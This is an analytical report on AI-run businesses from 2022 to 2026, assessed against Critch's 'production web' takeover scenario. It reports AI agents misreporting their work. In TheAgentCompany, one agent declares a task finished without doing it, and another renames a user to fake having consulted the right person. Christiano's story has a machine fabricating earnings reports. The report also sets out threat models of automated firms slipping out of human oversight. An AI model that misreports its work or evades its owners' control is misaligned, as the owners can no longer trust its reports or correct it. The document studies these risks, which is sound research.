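# Businesses run by AI agents, 2022–2026, as early tests of the production web scenario

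## The production web story and what would count as a test of it

An AI-run business is one in which an AI system makes most of the day-to-day decisions, such as what to stock and what to charge. People may still own the firm, pay its rent and do its physical work. Since 2022, people have let AI systems run shops, trade, hold crypto assets and manage parts of companies, sometimes in simulation and sometimes with real money and customers.

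The production web is a network of automated companies that supply one another and come to need nothing from companies or people outside the network. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) how such a network might grow out of ordinary commerce and lead to human extinction. Nobody can test the ending of this story, but even a very small business run by AI agents can offer some evidence about the early part, in which firms hand decisions to software and software does business with software.

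### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. On its own, it answers a question and stops. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as an email to a wholesaler, and ordinary software sends it. The reply comes back to the model as new text, and the model writes its next action.

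The scaffold is the software around the model. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a model running a shop needs a file to store March's prices if it will use them in June. The scaffold provides that file, along with standing instructions and tools, and sometimes connects the model to other models that act as its colleagues. When an AI-run business does badly, it can be hard to tell whether the problem lies in the model or the scaffold.

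A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that different models face the same conditions. For example, a simulated shop is a benchmark if every model starts with the same cash and is scored on what is left at the end. A real shop can't serve as a benchmark because no two runs get the same customers, but it can go wrong in ways nobody thought to program.

In this report, the owner is the person or firm that provides the capital and sets the agent's goal. A counterparty is any other business, whether run by humans or AI, that the agent deals with.

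### From office software to a closed economy

Critch's story begins with several tech companies selling "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers like the software, and they discover that it can also direct their staff, and even settle quarrels, and that they have more or less automated their own jobs. The tools spread through nearly every industry and in some firms extend to the chief executive's job. Firms that automate less fall behind, so the rest automate too.

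In the story, a highly automated firm answers faster and closes more deals. Over time, the mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy by trading with one another. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together these firms make up the production web, which can now operate without input from any outside company. One member develops an engineering assistant that can, among other things, upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

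For a while people live well, with cheap and plentiful goods. Banks with human managers are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing very well. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing something other than human well-being, the facilities are well defended and everybody depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

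Critch then describes variants of the story that all end the same way. In one, coding assistants automate the engineers before anyone automates the managers. In another, banks automate as well and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. A fast variant begins with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Dozens of them are brokering deals by day 60, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build factories.

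Critch calls what the variants have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who is in front and navigating. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which acts as a control loop. Faster ways of producing gain ground on slower ones, including people, whichever job or firm automates first. On this view, reforming or shutting down one company may not stop the process, since another can take over its part. Critch therefore wants people to work on reducing the pressure as well as on making each system loyal.

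He credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", meaning an economy that runs without people. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each replacement makes sense as a way to increase profit. Then an algorithmic fund buys the firm, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials to other firms like it. In the simplest version, one company makes mining robots from steel, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever even if no one else wanted either product.

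Alexander doubted his own idea, with good reason. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next to sell to those companies, and so on, so nobody has a motive to finance a loop of companies that serves no one. Such a loop would have to form by accident, possibly through accumulated error. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the layer before it wants, the hundredth may be far from what people want.

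Critch's story supplies a motive, which Alexander's lacked. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retell the story in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, and state that automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. A closed loop can therefore form without anyone wanting one, if each firm simply prefers quick suppliers. Critch and Russell sort harms by who is accountable for them, and they place the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", the category for harms where no single group is accountable. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. In that case, people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

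### Disloyal agents or loyal agents in a bad equilibrium

Replying to Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why firms that are loyal to their shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. (In his sense, an AI system is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants.) A firm with aligned software, he argued, would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, and then give the proceeds to its owners. Competition explains why firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but it does not determine what happens to the profits. If food and oxygen ran short, a loyal agent would work to secure them. Before that happened, a loyal automated chief executive would warn the board that it was coming.

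He also thought the competitive cost of looking after people was tiny. Suppose everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. By Christiano's estimate that person's share of the world falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss comes out nearer a third, which helps his case.)

Critch answered that in his scenario the board has told the software to stop checking with it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board orders it to make more and more decisions without them, perhaps even after the software warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a joint slowdown. Critch also objected to treating alignment as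 something a system either has or lacks. He thinks of it as a quantity in which small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thought an agent that keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants was a textbook case of misalignment, and that the remedy was to build better agents. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the firms in his story, but still claimed that the web as a whole could be badly misaligned with humanity while each part stayed loyal enough for the people who deal with it to let it run.

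The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two views also predict different things. If Christiano is right, even a single agent with no competitors should mislead its owner or do things it can easily tell the owner would forbid. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), published soon after Critch's scenario, describes machines that Christiano later said were all misaligned. One of them fabricates a factory's earnings reports although it can foresee that its customers will be angry when they find out. If Critch is right, one could inspect each agent and find no such fault. The owner would have approved every loosening of control, and the gap would widen as rivals got faster and shrink if they went away. In principle, an experimenter could test the two views by adding competitors while keeping the agent the same, then substituting a more loyal agent while keeping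 the competitors the same.

Another participant in the thread suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can correct the software's behavior in a couple of days, the boards in Critch's story start out with nearly loyal agents and give up the check-ins under pressure. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's diagnosis looks better. This seems the most useful remark in the thread for anyone running a shop with an AI agent, because they can count the hours they spend on supervision and ask what the business would lose or gain without it.

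Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, added that the United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI and computing industries, and that their governments already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than extinction. He thought that with honest AI advisers, these governments would see the danger and could force a halt. Critch's own estimate was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century. He has since become more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out by about 2050, and a further 35% chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-like ability.

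Kulveit and colleagues (2025) support Critch's side of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people only because they needed people to take part, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough once they no longer do. Christiano's objection also seems to have influenced the story. In the 2021 version, each firm's goal was roughly to maximise production, and Christiano asked why any firm loyal to its shareholders would have that goal. In the version by Critch and Russell, the goal is a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. That is easier to believe, though the software still learns from what executives do rather than from what shareholders want.

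### Four steps and the pressure behind them

At the scale of a business that people can observe, the production web story has four steps: AI-run businesses form, keep operating, come to depend on one another, and drift from what their owners want. Competitive pressure drives all four.

Formation means that an AI agent takes over enough of a firm's decisions for the firm to run on them. A small experiment can show this almost directly. An experimenter gives an agent a budget and a shelf to stock, keeps a log, and counts which decisions the agent made and which a person made for it. The count has to include all the approvals, repairs, labour and money that people supply to a business they describe as autonomous. An agent whose orders go out only after an employee has corrected them is still close to the management assistant in Critch's opening scene. One working example is enough to prove that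 formation can happen, but a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, and how much weaker is disputed.

The next step is persistence, meaning that the business pays its costs and recovers from its mistakes without a rescue. This is hard to test because Critch's slow stories run for years, while an experiment may run for weeks. A simulation can cover a year of trading quickly, but only with the customers and mishaps that its designers put in. The result is also hard to interpret if the owner keeps adding money for the sake of research, since the business then persists because of the owner. The test is whether it would have survived on its own revenue after paying for the model and the human help.

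Two AI-run businesses interlock when they come to depend on trade or agreements with each other, not merely when they trade. Experimenters can test for this by removing one partner and seeing whether the other can carry on. They can test the motive that Critch and Russell propose by offering an agent a human supplier and an automated one at the same price, then seeing which it picks and whether speed was the reason. They can also watch for agreements among agents that leave the owners or customers worse off. No small experiment can show a closed loop of production, which would take mines, power stations and factories. Two toy companies that swap steel for robots, as in Alexander's example, would show only that the loop is logically possible, which nobody doubted.

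Drift is a growing gap between what a business does and what its human owners want. Showing it takes at least two measurements, some time apart, and a record of what the owners originally wanted. Other failures are easy to mistake for drift. An agent that sells below cost because of arithmetic errors has failed its owners, but it hasn't drifted. Nor has an agent that flatters its owner as much in its tenth week as in its first, though it may be disloyal. Even real drift doesn't settle the question between Christiano and Critch. That depends on how the agent behaves when the owner wants control back. If it obeys, and the owner had simply stopped asking, the case looks like Critch's. If it resists or gives a misleading report, the case points to Christiano's.

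A single shop cannot show whether competitive pressure makes firms that automate less lose out. Evidence for that claim has to come from rival firms in one market or from figures on how fast businesses hand work over to AI. Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) matters most here. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people's resistance. Critch's story is a little better, since it includes worried officials and citizens who demand a shutdown, but they lose every time. A fair test would record refusals as well as adoptions, including customers who will not deal with a machine and firms that stay in business even though their boards keep a weekly check-in.

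## Chatbots given money and machines given executive titles, 2022–2023

In 2022 and 2023, people tried two quick ways to form an AI-run business. Some companies gave a program an executive's title, and some people gave a chatbot money and promised to carry out its orders. Both attracted a lot of attention, which makes it harder to see what the software actually decided.

### A chief executive made of software

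In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese developer of online games, appointed as its "rotating" chief executive Tang Yu, a program shown on screen as a human figure. According to the website Meta-Guide, the post was at the company's main subsidiary, and the program had previously held the title of AI vice president.

Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, reported the company's account of Tang Yu's job in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. NetDragon said the "AI team" that included Tang Yu had helped with more than 300,000 pending matters, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, completed about 1,300 internal rewards and demerits, and managed 90% of the company's leave reviews. If the data showed that an employee was working longer hours or performing less well, Tang Yu would talk to that person and write a report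 for their manager.

Most of this is office administration. The rewards and demerits come closest to an executive's power, but the company's figures don't show whether a manager made the final decision. Yu Le, who ran NetDragon's digital human program, told Cheng that Tang Yu would need to collect data for a long time before it could make decisions on its own. A program also can't sign a contract or be held liable for one in court, so legal authority stayed with the people who ran the company.

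By Yu's account, the handover NetDragon announced had hardly begun, so Tang Yu looks a lot like the management assistants at the start of Critch's story, before they have taken over anyone's job.

The company's results do not show what the appointment achieved either. NetDragon's *Announcement of Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* reported revenue growth of 11.8%, but Tang Yu had held the title for only about four months of that year. It is also unclear what happened to the post. In August 2026 the financial data site Zonebourse still listed "Yu Tang" as the subsidiary's chief executive, in the format it uses for people, but such an entry can easily stay online after the job has ended.

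### A person as the hands of a chatbot

In HustleGPT, by contrast, the software had no title but gave the orders. Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer in Oklahoma City, started the project on March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

Fall began the experiment as a joke. He told the model to play a ruthless entrepreneur with no fear of the law, and it refused. *HustleGPT* (Concha, 2023) reports, from an interview with Fall, that a milder prompt produced a plan to buy a used lawnmower for $50, print flyers and mow lawns in the neighborhood. This may have been the soundest business idea of the experiment, since people do pay for mowing. Fall did not want to mow lawns, so he added "no manual labor" to the prompt.

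*OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) printed the final version of Fall's prompt. It gave GPT-4 $100 and one goal, to turn it into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without breaking the law. Fall promised to do everything GPT-4 said and keep it informed of the cash total.

GPT-4 proposed Green Gadget Guru, an affiliate marketing site about environmentally friendly products that would earn a commission when readers followed its links and bought something. Fall (2023) described on Twitter how the model chose the layout, including a five-column grid of product categories. It also wrote a first article about kitchen gadgets that named real products. Fall paid $8.16 for the web address and $28 or $29 (accounts differ) for hosting. With $62.84 left, GPT-4 recommended spending $40 on Facebook and Instagram ads and keeping the rest in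 reserve, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Happened When I Told GPT-4, "Here's $100, Go Make Money"*.

Fall told the financial technology company Mercury that he wanted to "put the robot in charge and act as its servant" (Mercury, *How to use AI to bootstrap*, 2023). He handed over a good deal but kept more control than this suggests. He redrew the logo that an image generator had made from GPT-4's prompt. On the second day he gave the model a new target of $100,000, and it produced bigger plans, including an online store and subscription software. The business was legally Fall's, since a chatbot cannot hold a bank account or owe anything to investors. His decision to report every step on Twitter mattered more than any decision GPT-4 made.

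### Where the money came from

Fall's Twitter following grew from 3,713 to 87,903 by March 19. Readers began offering to invest, and he passed their offers to GPT-4, which could accept, refuse or negotiate. One investor paid $100 for 4% of the revenue. Another paid $500 for 2%, and based on that price Fall reported a valuation of $25,000 for the site, which had one article. In his thread, Fall then listed $1,378.84 in total cash on hand, which included whatever remained of his own $100. Mercury instead reported that figure as the sum raised in a single day.

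By March 18 the balance was $7,788.84, although Mercury also reported that Fall took no more funding after that single day. Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* reports that Fall opened a server on the chat service Discord on March 17 with a $5 entry fee, and that more than 1,000 people quickly joined. These fees may explain the $6,410 increase in the balance, which equals 1,282 entry fees, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. Rylah's *What happened with HustleGPT* (2023) described the money as investments, while Dupré's *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?* called it donations.

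On any of these readings, people were paying to support or watch the experiment. The business itself reported $130 in revenue, mostly from promoted tweets. Mercury found that a month after the start, the business had one active partnership and no revenue from sales. An advertiser in Fall's thread was buying access to his followers, not to readers of Green Gadget Guru. On the second day, one Twitter user pointed out that the thread was apparently the project's main source of income and had not been HustleGPT's idea.

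GPT-4 tried to use the attention to get a working site built. When CNN invited Fall for an interview, GPT-4 advised using the airtime to recruit a web designer and a writer. Fall hired freelancers, but they never finished the site. Dupré found that every product category had the same picture of a plain green shirt and no products to click on, and that the blog contained placeholder text apart from the first article. Fall explained that it was an "AI directed website moving at human speed".

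On April 12 Fall announced that the project would come second to his other work, and some followers accused him of grifting. Some months later the web address returned an error. Dupré asked whether the roughly $7,700 had ever gone into the business but had received no reply when the article appeared. Fall had meanwhile put his time into Makeshift, an online community for people experimenting with AI, which he had conceived without ChatGPT's help. A January 2025 update to Market Realist's *Someone gave ChatGPT $100 to 'make as much money as possible'* described the funding claims as unverified.

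HustleGPT is a poor test of GPT-4 as a manager because nobody carried out its plan, so we don't know whether a finished site would have earned any commissions. The project also provides little evidence about persistence. A business that starts with $100 and makes no sales should soon run out of money, but this one had more than $7,000 within days and stopped when its human lost the time or the interest.

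### The imitators

A software developer who uses the name jtmuller5 kept a public list of people trying the same thing. In March, Asia Business Daily counted about 70 participants, five of whom, including Fall, reported earning more than a dollar. A later version of the list, *The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023), has 202 ventures and 27 "money makers", or about 13%. A screenshot of a single sale or donation was enough to qualify as a money maker, so one dollar from a friend would have counted.

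Several of the 27 ventures sold to people drawn to the challenge. One offered a guide to GPT-4 and another sold T-shirts with AI jokes. The 100k Homepage sold advertising and tools to other HustleGPT ventures. This was the closest example on the list to AI-run businesses supplying one another, though people ran the businesses on both sides.

The list's keeper also described his own attempt in *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, published in AI Co-Founded. He recalls that GPT-4 first told him to sell basketballs and jerseys because the American college basketball tournament was on. He didn't want to, so he suggested his own ideas until the model agreed to one, a set of ready-made questions for learning to program with a chatbot. GPT-4 then supplied a name, a slogan and course outlines. He called it a co-founder, but he had chosen the business himself. If other participants steered the chatbot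 in the same way, and the temptation must have been strong, many of the 202 ventures were businesses run by people who used it as a fast writing assistant.

One imitator did much better. Rhett Mankind asked GPT-4 to help him launch a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or in the hope that others will buy it too. Fortune (2023) reported that he started with $69 and spent another $500 on the launch, and that a malicious bot then bought nearly all the tokens. Mankind was ready to give up, but his Twitter followers voted for him to continue. GPT-4 suggested crowdfunding, with tokens given out in proportion to each person's contribution. The second launch succeeded, and the coin, now named Turbo, reached a market value of about $77 million.

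The crowdfunding advice was good and addressed the problem that had made the first attempt fail. But a memecoin has no use beyond the interest people take in it, so a story about an AI inventing one is most of the product. Turbo could therefore benefit from attention directly, without having to turn it into sales of kitchen gadgets as Green Gadget Guru had to.

### Replacing the person with a loop

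GPT-4 gave an instruction, Fall carried it out and reported the new cash total, and GPT-4 gave the next instruction. In spring 2023 two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, automated the human's part of this loop.

BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, showed the idea in its simplest form. The user entered a goal and a first task. The program sent the task to a language model and stored the answer in a database. It then prompted the model to list new tasks based on that answer and put the task list in order, and sent the top task back to the model. Auto-GPT, by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, added tools so the model could search the web, save files and run code. By default, the user had to approve each action, but could turn this off and leave the program running.

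Suppose the goal is to make money selling kitchen gadgets. The first task might be to research popular gadgets, and the model returns a list of ten. It then adds tasks such as comparing prices, studying competitors and defining the target customer. Each task produces a document, which leads to more research. A human founder would notice if three weeks passed without a customer, but nothing in the loop forces the program to stop researching and sell something, because the model judges its own progress and a market study can always be more thorough.

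Repetition had a more mechanical cause in the scaffold's memory. If the scaffold fails to retrieve a competitor study that the model wrote twenty steps earlier, the model has no record of it and may well request it again. A poor result can do more damage than a missing one. If the model invents a wholesaler and the program stores the name as a finding, later steps will plan deliveries from a company that doesn't exist.

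Small error rates also compound over many steps. A program that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't catch its mistakes has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without one. Fall had been catching such mistakes with little comment. For example, when GPT-4's first choice of web address was over budget, he and the model chose another.

The original BabyAGI could not act on the world. Given a task such as "contact a supplier", it generated text about contacting a supplier, which it stored as the result. Auto-GPT could do somewhat more, but it had to use websites built for people, and running a business also requires somebody to open accounts and take responsibility for them and for payments.

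Richards had joined the HustleGPT challenge early, under his Twitter name. His entry on jtmuller5's list is "EntrepreneurGPT", described as "Autonomous GPT-4" and marked "building". It is not among the 27 ventures that had earned a dollar.

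## Simulated software companies made of role-playing language models

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI gave a single model a to-do list. In the summer of 2023, two groups of researchers introduced scaffolds that arrange copies of a language model into a small simulated software company. ChatDev came from a team at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and MetaGPT came from the company DeepWisdom and several universities. A person types a sentence describing a program, and the simulated company designs, writes and tests it.

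### One model with several job titles

The simulated employees in ChatDev, such as the chief executive, the programmer and the tester, all run on the same model and differ only in the prompt each receives before a conversation starts. This prompt describes the role, the goal of the current stage, the available tools and the conditions for ending the conversation (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ChatDev*). *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles: three chief officers (executive, product and technology), a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester.

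The work always goes through design, coding and testing in that order. Each subtask is a conversation between two roles, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Suppose the request is for Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The officers decide what kind of program to make. The programmer writes the code and then fills in any parts it skipped, the reviewer reads the code and asks for changes, and the tester runs it and passes on any error messages. A subtask ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions in a row change nothing. The next phase receives only the result, so the programmer sees the design but not the discussion behind it.

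Language models often respond to a vague instruction by making something up. ChatDev therefore has the agent receiving an instruction ask for details, such as the exact name of a library the program needs, before it answers.

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) thought that idle chatter between models caused errors, so the models in *MetaGPT* exchange documents instead. They play a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester. Each role starts work when the documents it needs are in a shared pool, then adds its own document in a set format. The engineer also runs its own code and gets up to three attempts to fix what fails.

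### A drawing app that became a color meter

Hong and colleagues published the documents from one small project. The user asked for a Python program with a window for drawing an image. According to the product manager's document, however, the boss wanted a color meter, a tool that shows the red, green and blue values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. The document set out goals and user stories for the meter and compared it with five existing products.

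The architect then chose the software libraries and listed four files to write. It wrote "The requirement is clear to me" under the heading for anything unclear. The project manager turned each file into a task. The paper prints only one file of the engineer's code, which makes a button that opens a color palette and remembers the user's choice. That would be more useful in a drawing program than in a meter. The tester wrote two tests, which check that the color starts as black and that it can change to white. The line that would load the engineer's code is disabled, so the test file as printed would fail if someone ran it by itself. The last picture nevertheless shows a working drawing app.

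The researchers most likely mixed up documents from two projects when they compiled the appendix, so this shouldn't count as a failure of MetaGPT. But it illustrates a weakness of the design. An architect that works only from the requirements document can't tell that the document describes the wrong product, and every later stage repeats the mistake.

### What a program cost in 2023

Each team tested its own system against the other's. Tokens are the word fragments in which model providers measure and charge for text.

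| Tested by | System | Time per program | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-Engineer (one agent) | 16 seconds | 7,183 | 0.14 out of 1 |
| Qian and colleagues | MetaGPT | 154 seconds | 29,279 | 0.15 out of 1 |
| Qian and colleagues | ChatDev | 148 seconds | 22,949 | 0.40 out of 1 |
| Hong and colleagues | ChatDev | 762 seconds | 19,292 | 2.25 out of 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | MetaGPT | 541 seconds | 31,255 | 3.75 out of 4 |

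Each system scored highest in its own developers' test. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, while Hong and colleagues mainly used the stronger GPT-4 and had people grade the programs from seven tasks. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on GPT-3.5 for five tasks, its score fell from 3.8 to 2.8. The choice of model therefore made a large difference, and the two rankings provide little evidence about whether agents in a simulated software company should communicate through conversation or written documents.

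The ChatDev score multiplies three numbers: the share of programs with no unfinished placeholders (56%), the share that run (88%), and a measure of how closely the code matches the request in meaning (0.80). None of these measures whether the program works as it should. A Gomoku game that declared a winner after four stones could score very well. Better evidence comes from side-by-side comparisons, in which people preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's 90% of the time. Even so, Qian and colleagues considered such systems more suitable for prototypes than for complex real applications, because the agents tended to write simple logic and sometimes used fixed placeholder data where a program needed a database.

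Both papers present evidence that the roles help. On two tasks, a MetaGPT engineer working alone cost $0.92 per program and produced code that didn't work. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the cost to $1.39, and the code received the top score, though it still needed an average of 2.5 manual corrections. In ChatDev, removing the role descriptions from the prompts lowered the quality score from 0.40 to 0.22.

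A preference for graphical interfaces in the programmer's role explains the ChatDev result. Without it, the model wrote command-line programs. An owner could add that preference to a single agent's prompt without simulating a company, so the result is weaker evidence for organising agents that way.

A similar problem affects MetaGPT's result on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of them, compared with the 67% OpenAI reported for GPT-4 alone. But when Hong and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its answers. Against the best of those averages, MetaGPT's advantage shrinks from 19 percentage points to about five.

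### A new employee at TheAgentCompany

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm and had an agent work there. The firm has a code repository, shared office files, a project planner and a chat service, all running on real open-source software. A language model plays the firm's staff, each of whom has a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. Researchers can reset everything between tests.

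The benchmark has 175 tasks in software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. Xu and colleagues based many of them on a US Department of Labor database of what people do in their jobs. Designing and checking the tasks took 20 people about 3,000 hours altogether.

Each task has several checkpoints worth points. An agent completes the task only if it passes them all. The second, more generous score gives half its weight to the fraction of points earned and half to full completion:

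score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns six points out of eight scores 0.375, and one that earns all eight scores 1. Such a large penalty for unfinished work makes sense in an office, where a nearly finished payroll can be a serious problem.

The best completion rate was 24.0% with the version of the agent software that Xu and colleagues used first. In a later round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit, at an average cost of more than $4 per task. The agents generally did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although many people would find spreadsheet work easier than programming.

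Some failures were social. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting her. Others were mechanical, such as failing to close a welcome message that covered the page. When one agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, it renamed another user to match. An owner who looked only at the name on the chat would have thought the agent had consulted the right person.

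It is hard to tell how much agents have since improved on this benchmark. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), a page on a website that compiles model scores, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 52.4%, but does not indicate whether this score includes partial credit. The top three agents in the tests by Xu and colleagues scored nine to ten points higher with partial credit than on full completion. If 52.4% includes partial credit and the gap has stayed the same, the full-completion score would be a little over 40%. The page lists only nine models, so it may omit a stronger one.

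Newer benchmarks with different tasks give a better idea of current agents. In *EverydayBench* (2026), the best two passed 54.55% of everyday digital tasks, and the average across all 23 combinations of agent and model was 32.3%. The best agent on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard passed 45.9% of 122 tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with the 24% and 30% from TheAgentCompany, but even the leading agents fail about half of the tasks in these newer tests.

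### One strong agent or a team

Xu and colleagues also compared a single agent, which completed 8.6% of the tasks, with a team of agents called OWL RolePlay, which completed 4.0%. Both ran on GPT-4o. OWL's main agent delegated web browsing to a specialist agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent revised the plan and delegated again, the specialist often failed to resume where it had stopped.

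The two scaffolds differed in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether teams are worse. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents and teams more fairly by giving both the same budget of thinking tokens. Single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela suggest that many of the advantages reported for teams come from using more computation.

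They also give a theoretical reason, based on a result called the data processing inequality. Let A be the correct answer, C everything one agent has read, and M the message it writes for the next agent. Since the message comes only from what the agent has read,

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C),

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This favors the single agent only if it makes good use of everything in front of it. Tran and Kiela accordingly expect teams to catch up when an agent handles a long text badly, or when the team gets more computing.

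On the other side, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof by Tang and colleagues that a team's relative advantage grows with the number of steps in a task. It also cites Meyerson and colleagues, who completed a million-step task without an error by breaking it into single steps. The two sides agree more than they appear to, because each holds constant something that the other varies. A single agent's attention becomes less reliable over a long job, while each handover between agents loses information, and the better arrangement depends on which loss is larger. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, finding that teams tend to help when the parts of a job can proceed separately and can hurt when the parts depend closely on each other.

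Writing a small program is mostly dependent work. Coding agents now attempt much larger programs than ChatDev did. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to build games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex fully succeeded on 26 of 47 tasks. The tested agents passed between 97.7% and 99.6% of the basic checks on average, but fully succeeded on only 14.9% to 55.3% of the tasks. Quality scores that average over many checks, as several of the 2023 scores did in some way, can therefore be high even when half the products are defective.

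### How teams of agents fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They read traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how the failures were distributed in an early set of more than 200 traces from seven frameworks. The Berkeley team later expanded the collection to about 1,600 traces, which is one reason sources give different figures.

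In the early set, 41.8% of the failures were specification problems, such as agents disobeying the task description, repeating steps or losing the conversation history. Another 36.9% were coordination failures, such as ignoring a colleague's input or not asking for clarification. The taxonomy's term for this group is "inter-agent misalignment", but it doesn't refer to loyalty to an owner in Christiano's sense. The remaining 21.3% were verification failures, where nobody checked the result properly. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails.

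Better-written job descriptions alone probably would not prevent two failures in five. The Berkeley researchers used two case studies to see how the taxonomy could guide repairs, and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions. Similarly, the agent in TheAgentCompany that failed to introduce itself had clear instructions.

Copies of one model should be weakest at checking each other's work. Suppose a programmer leaves a serious mistake in 20 programs out of 100. An independent reviewer who catches three quarters of such mistakes would leave five. A reviewer running on the same model as the programmer might overlook the same mistakes, and in the worst case all 20 would remain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two related failures among agents estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct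 minority view. In the other, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier stages had found real evidence.

In ChatDev, telling a copy of the model to be a careful reviewer made it more likely to find faults, including parts of the program that the programmer had never written. ChatDev and MetaGPT also benefited from running the code, a check that didn't depend on the model's opinion. ChatDev's testing phase raised the share of programs that ran from 81% to 88%. In MetaGPT, letting the engineer run its code reduced the average number of human corrections per program from 2.25 to 0.83.

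### An organisation chart without a market

As evidence about formation, these systems show that a company's structure is very cheap to copy. A human firm has to find a product manager, pay a salary and wait for the person to learn the job, whereas MetaGPT's three extra roles cost 47 cents per program. The lack of an organisation chart has therefore not been the main obstacle to an AI-run business since 2023. Later businesses also gave company roles to agents, including Anthropic's office shop, which acquired an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, and HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents.

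The job titles are misleading, because the chief executive in ChatDev makes almost none of the decisions that define the job. A person chooses the product by typing the request, and the researchers fixed the stages, the roles and the order in which the agents speak. The company has no budget, so it can't run out of money, and no agent has to decide whether the program is worth building. These firms do show division of labor, but people did most of the management when they wrote the scaffold.

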